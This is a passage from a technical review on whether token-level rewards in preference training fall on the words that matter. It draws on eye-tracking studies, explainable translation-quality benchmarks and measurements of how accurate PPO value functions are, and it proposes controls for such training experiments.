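The closest comparison with people's actual reading comes from eye tracking. In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) recorded the eye movements of 24 people as they read and rated pairs of chat responses. They compared how long people looked at each word with how much attention the word received inside various language models, including three reward models. Attention in the original Llama 3.1 model generally matched human reading better than attention in a reward model built from it,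 so the study gives no sign that training on preferences makes attention more like human reading.

This result is limited evidence about ABC because ABC uses the attention from the last token in the last layer, whereas Lopez-Cardona and colleagues added up the attention each word received from the whole response, in whichever layer matched the readers best. Word length may also explain some of the match. People looked at long words for longer, with an average correlation of 0.43, and tokenizers split long words into more pieces, whose attention the researchers combined.

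The study also doesn't connect people's gaze with their own choices. Readers spent slightly longer per word on the rejected responses, but the labels "preferred" and "rejected" came from the original dataset, not from the people whose eyes were tracked. Someone may also linger on a word because it is hard to read. *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling* (2026) cites evidence that adding gaze data can make reward models more accurate. If so, gaze contains some information about preferences, but that wouldn't show whether token rewards fall on the right words.

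### Translation errors as the closest measured case

Researchers have compared explanations of a score with human marks much more thoroughly in machine translation. Like a reward model, an automatic quality metric reads a whole text and gives it one number. These studies test whether an explanation of that number picks out the words that annotators marked as errors.

*The Eval4NLP Shared Task on Explainable Quality Estimation* (Fomicheva, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition on this question. Systems had to predict the quality of a translated sentence and rank its words by how much they lowered that quality. To create the answer key, up to four annotators rated each translation with a slider and were told to highlight every word needed to justify their rating and no others. A word counted as an error if most annotators highlighted it. The test used 3,355 imperfect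 translations in four language pairs.

The table gives results for words in the translation. Each cell shows the AUC, then the share of marked words that the system ranked at the top.

| Source of the word ranking | Estonian–English | Romanian–English | Russian–German | German–Chinese |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Training on synthetic word labels | 0.90 / 0.73 | 0.95 / 0.78 | 0.93 / 0.74 | 0.85 / 0.57 |
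| Scaled attention | 0.82 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.68 | 0.75 / 0.47 | 0.68 / 0.37 |
| Combined gradient methods | 0.66 / 0.41 | 0.68 / 0.38 | 0.54 / 0.23 | 0.51 / 0.18 |
| LIME | 0.62 / 0.43 | 0.63 / 0.42 | 0.40 / 0.16 | 0.46 / 0.14 |
| SHAP | 0.62 / 0.34 | 0.67 / 0.30 | 0.52 / 0.23 | 0.55 / 0.22 |
| Random | 0.50 / 0.25 | 0.52 / 0.19 | 0.49 / 0.22 | 0.50 / 0.17 |

LIME changes the text in many small ways and fits a simple linear model to the resulting scores. SHAP estimates Shapley values, which *SCAR* also uses. LIME, SHAP and the gradient methods did at best slightly better than chance on Russian–German and German–Chinese, two pairs for which the organisers provided no rated translations for training.

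Attention did best among the systems in the table that had no word labels. That system multiplied each attention weight by the length of the value vector at that position. This uses some of the information that ABC discards, though a vector's length can't show whether a word raised or lowered the score. That limitation mattered less in this competition because the annotators marked only faults.

On Romanian–English, the systems using attention, gradients and LIME predicted the sentence ratings equally well (correlation 0.90), but their AUCs for individual words were 0.88, 0.68 and 0.63. On German–Chinese, the winning system's sentence predictions had a correlation of only 0.29 with the human ratings, but its AUC was 0.85. A system can therefore find the errors without predicting people's overall judgments well, and predicting those judgments well may not be enough to explain them.

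The winning system was trained to find errors, using synthetic word labels that its developers made by comparing machine translations with human ones. Its success therefore doesn't show that errors can be extracted from a score. The SHAP result is hard to compare with the others because SHAP was applied to a less accurate scorer. Fomicheva and colleagues suggest that the gradient methods did badly because the team computed gradients at the input embeddings, which contain no information about context. P2T also computes its gradients at the input embeddings.

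*Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Natural Language Generation* (2022) points out that datasets of this kind test whether an explanation is plausible. This is the right test for localisation if people marked what they had reacted to, but it doesn't show that the scorer relied on the same words.

#### Explaining metrics that use a reference translation

In *The Inside Story*, Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues (2023) asked the same question about COMET and UniTE, two metrics that can compare a translation with a human reference. They used MQM annotations of translated news and TED talks. The table shows results averaged over three language pairs, with UniTE given both the source text and the reference.

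| Explanation | UniTE, AUC | UniTE, recall | COMET, AUC | COMET, recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gradient size | 0.606 | 0.257 | 0.582 | 0.250 |
| Attention | 0.659 | 0.342 | 0.608 | 0.268 |
| Attention scaled by gradients | 0.693 | 0.351 | 0.669 | 0.295 |
| Match with source and reference words | 0.646 | 0.309 | 0.669 | 0.350 |

All these methods beat an AUC of 0.5, the expected result for a random ranking, so the explanations contain information about errors. But even the best ones put only about a third of the marked words at the top. For COMET, checking how closely each word's embedding matched a word in the reference did slightly better than the best of them, with an AUC of 0.679, even though that check doesn't use the way COMET calculates its score.

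The attention results may also be better than a developer could expect from ABC. Rei and colleagues combined the five best attention heads because earlier studies had found this helped. ABC averages all the heads in the last layer, and a developer without marked spans has no obvious way to pick better heads.

Planted errors were easier to find than errors that translators had marked. Rei and colleagues generated 2,610 corrupted translations with inserted text, reversed negations, wrong names or wrong numbers. Recall was up to nearly 30 per cent higher for some kinds of planted error. A method that passes a planted-error test may therefore do much worse on the errors that people mark in ordinary text.

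Inserted text was the easiest to find, while COMET's explanations did poorly on negations, names and numbers. Rei and colleagues suggest that COMET may represent different numbers in similar ways because it encodes each sentence separately. In that case, the explanation may accurately reflect a metric that is barely sensitive to a change from 384,000 to 348,000.

#### Later systems and the limits of the comparison

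Some later systems predict error spans directly rather than extracting them from a finished score. *Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Machine Translation* (2023) describes several that find the errors first and calculate the score from their number, type and severity. It also warns that some translation errors are hard to capture by highlighting particular words.

*Is Human Annotation Necessary?* (2026) trained an error detector on its own outputs, without human marks. Before training, the model marked about as many major errors as minor ones, whereas human annotators marked 0.58 major errors for every minor one. Training brought the model's ratio close to theirs. This calibration is useful, but two annotators can have the same ratio and still mark entirely different words.

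Translation errors also relate much more simply to the overall judgment than the reasons for a preference do. Under the MQM scheme, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, a translation's score is by definition the sum of the weights of its marked errors. One major error and two minor ones give 5 + 1 + 1 = 7, and correcting the major error would reduce the total to 2.

The Eval4NLP annotators rated translations without such a formula, but they still marked only faults, and they could check each translation against its source text. Preferences between chat responses can also depend on the responses' merits and omissions, and on the rater's mistaken beliefs. The translation results therefore probably overestimate how well the same methods would find the words behind a preference.

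### Why better training is weak evidence

Rewards given during a response can make training less noisy even if they fall on the wrong words. Suppose a response has ten sentences, and each independently adds an amount with variance 1 to the final score. If the whole reward comes at the end and the value function predicts nothing useful, every token gets credit for the whole score, which has a variance of 10. For a token in the last sentence, nine tenths of that variance comes from earlier sentences, which the token could not have affected.

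Now suppose we give each sentence's contribution as a reward at its full stop. A token in the last sentence is then credited only with that sentence's contribution, which has a variance of 1. Across all ten sentences the variance averages 5.5, so the noise has almost halved, although all the reward falls on punctuation.

A good value function would remove the same noise, but researchers have found that the ones PPO learns can be very bad.

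*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) tested PPO's value networks on mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The researchers had the language model finish each partial solution 256 times and treated the share of correct answers as the true value. For DeepSeekMath 7B, the share of the network's predictions within 0.05 of the true value started low and rose to only 65 per cent. When the researchers sampled five next steps from the same point, the network identified the best one at close to the chance rate for most of training.

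Explained variance, the usual measure of quality, did not reveal the flaw. The networks scored 0.7 to 0.9, which suggests good training, but a network can score well just by separating easy problems from hard ones. Suppose the model solves half the problems about 90 per cent of the time and the others about 10 per cent of the time, and individual steps move these chances up or down by 10 points. A network that only distinguished the two groups would explain 94 per cent of the variation in the true values, yet it would rate every step within a solution as equally good.

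VinePPO replaces PPO's value network with direct sampling. At each reasoning step, the model writes nine new endings, and their average reward becomes the value estimate. All the tokens in a step share the same advantage. DeepSeekMath 7B reached PPO's best accuracy in about a third of the training steps and two thirds of the time. The researchers kept the other settings the same, so we can attribute the improvement to better value estimates, which is good evidence that more accurate credit helps training.

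Better training doesn't necessarily mean the credit is accurate, as a later test shows. In *TPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) estimated the true value at nine points in each of a model's solutions, using 128 continuations at each point. They then checked how often PPO's value function correctly predicted whether the chance of success rose or fell between neighbouring points. It was right 50.3 per cent of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.9 per cent at the last.

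Training with this value function still raised the average mathematics score of Qwen3-8B-Base from 23.1 to 37.5 per cent. GRPO, which gives every token in a response the same credit, reached 38.5 per cent. PPO can work with such poor estimates because its advantages also include the real outcome. In the settings Wang and colleagues analyse, a token's advantage is the final reward minus the predicted value. Tokens in correct solutions therefore tend to become more likely and tokens in wrong solutions less likely, even if the predicted values don't reflect which step mattered.

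Wang and colleagues also built a better value function, which adds up a contribution from each position and converts the total into a probability. When they trained different value functions for the same fixed language model, the new one predicted the direction of change with 52.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 50.7 per cent for a standard one with the same loss. After full training, however, the language model averaged 45.9 per cent, 8.4 points more than with ordinary PPO.

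The difference in directional accuracy was larger during full training, at 3.9 to 6.8 points over the last four checkpoints. Over the same period, the sign of the advantage was right 15.3 to 19.9 points more often. Some of that second gain may come from the range of the new value function's predictions, which always stay between 0 and 1, rather than from finding the important steps. Subtracting a prediction in that range from the final reward always gives a positive number for a correct answer and a negative one for a wrong answer. An ordinary value function can give predictions outside that range.

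Other studies suggest that more training alone won't fix the problem. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) trained two kinds of value model to fit the same fixed value function until they stopped improving. Increasing model size helped generative value models, which write text to reach an estimate, more than standard ones. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows two solutions in which the value did not fall at the error that later caused a contradiction. The paper attributes this to the value function predicting final success rather than the correctness of the current step. But an accurate value function should still fall when an error makes success less likely, so poor estimation may be part of the cause.

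Most of these measurements come from mathematics, where an answer key determines the reward. A value function trained on a reward model's scores for chat responses could be better or worse.

### Controls for training experiments

A training experiment is more informative about localisation if it compares a method with artificial credit that has the same total for each response but doesn't depend on what the words mean.

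| Control | What stays the same as in the method | What an advantage over this control would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform credit | The total, with some reward at every token | An uneven division helps |
| Random credit | The total and, if matched, the range of sizes | This uneven division is better than an arbitrary one |
| Credit shuffled within each response | The exact sizes of the token rewards | It matters which tokens get the large rewards |
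| Shares copied from another response of the same length | The sizes and their usual positions | It matters what the tokens are, beyond where they stand |

Copying the shares is worth the extra trouble because shuffling also moves credit towards or away from the end of the response. If a method usually puts a large reward near the end, shuffled credit could do worse just because its rewards arrive at different times.

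Of these controls, Chan and colleagues used only uniform credit, and Dutulescu and colleagues used constant and random weights. A convincing comparison would give the random credit the same range as the method's credit, run each version several times, and tune the learning rate equally carefully for each.

If a method beat every control, that would show that its choice of tokens helps raise the reward, but the reward model's scores could still fail to reflect what the raters reacted to.

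The table summarises the evidence for each family of methods. "None found" refers to the limited search described above.

| Family | Direct evidence from raters | Indirect evidence | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spans marked by raters | The raters' own reports, not yet checked by editing and asking again | Models trained on revisions of disliked spans won more comparisons | Omissions and tone have no clear location, and annotators mark different spans |
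| Attention weights | None found; the eye-tracking study did not link gaze to readers' own choices | AUC of 0.61 to 0.88 against marked translation errors, with scaling in the best cases | ABC gives good and bad words the same sign, and attention can collect on uninformative tokens |
| Deletion, partial scores and gradients | None found | AUC of 0.40 to 0.68 against marked translation errors; Shapley-based rewards trained better than uniform ones | Results depend on the filler and on scores for broken or unfinished text |
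| Trained token or segment rewards | None found | Benchmark gains and coloured examples | The aggregation rule affects the credit, and one segment can mix true and false claims |
| Implicit rewards from DPO | None found | Planted errors stood out in three summaries | High rewards on line breaks, and sensitivity to exact wording |
| Weighted preference losses | None found | Gradient-based weights trained better than constant or random ones | Good tokens in rejected responses still lose probability |
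| PPO's value function | None found | Comparison with sampled continuations in mathematics | Close to chance at choosing the best next step or predicting the direction of change |
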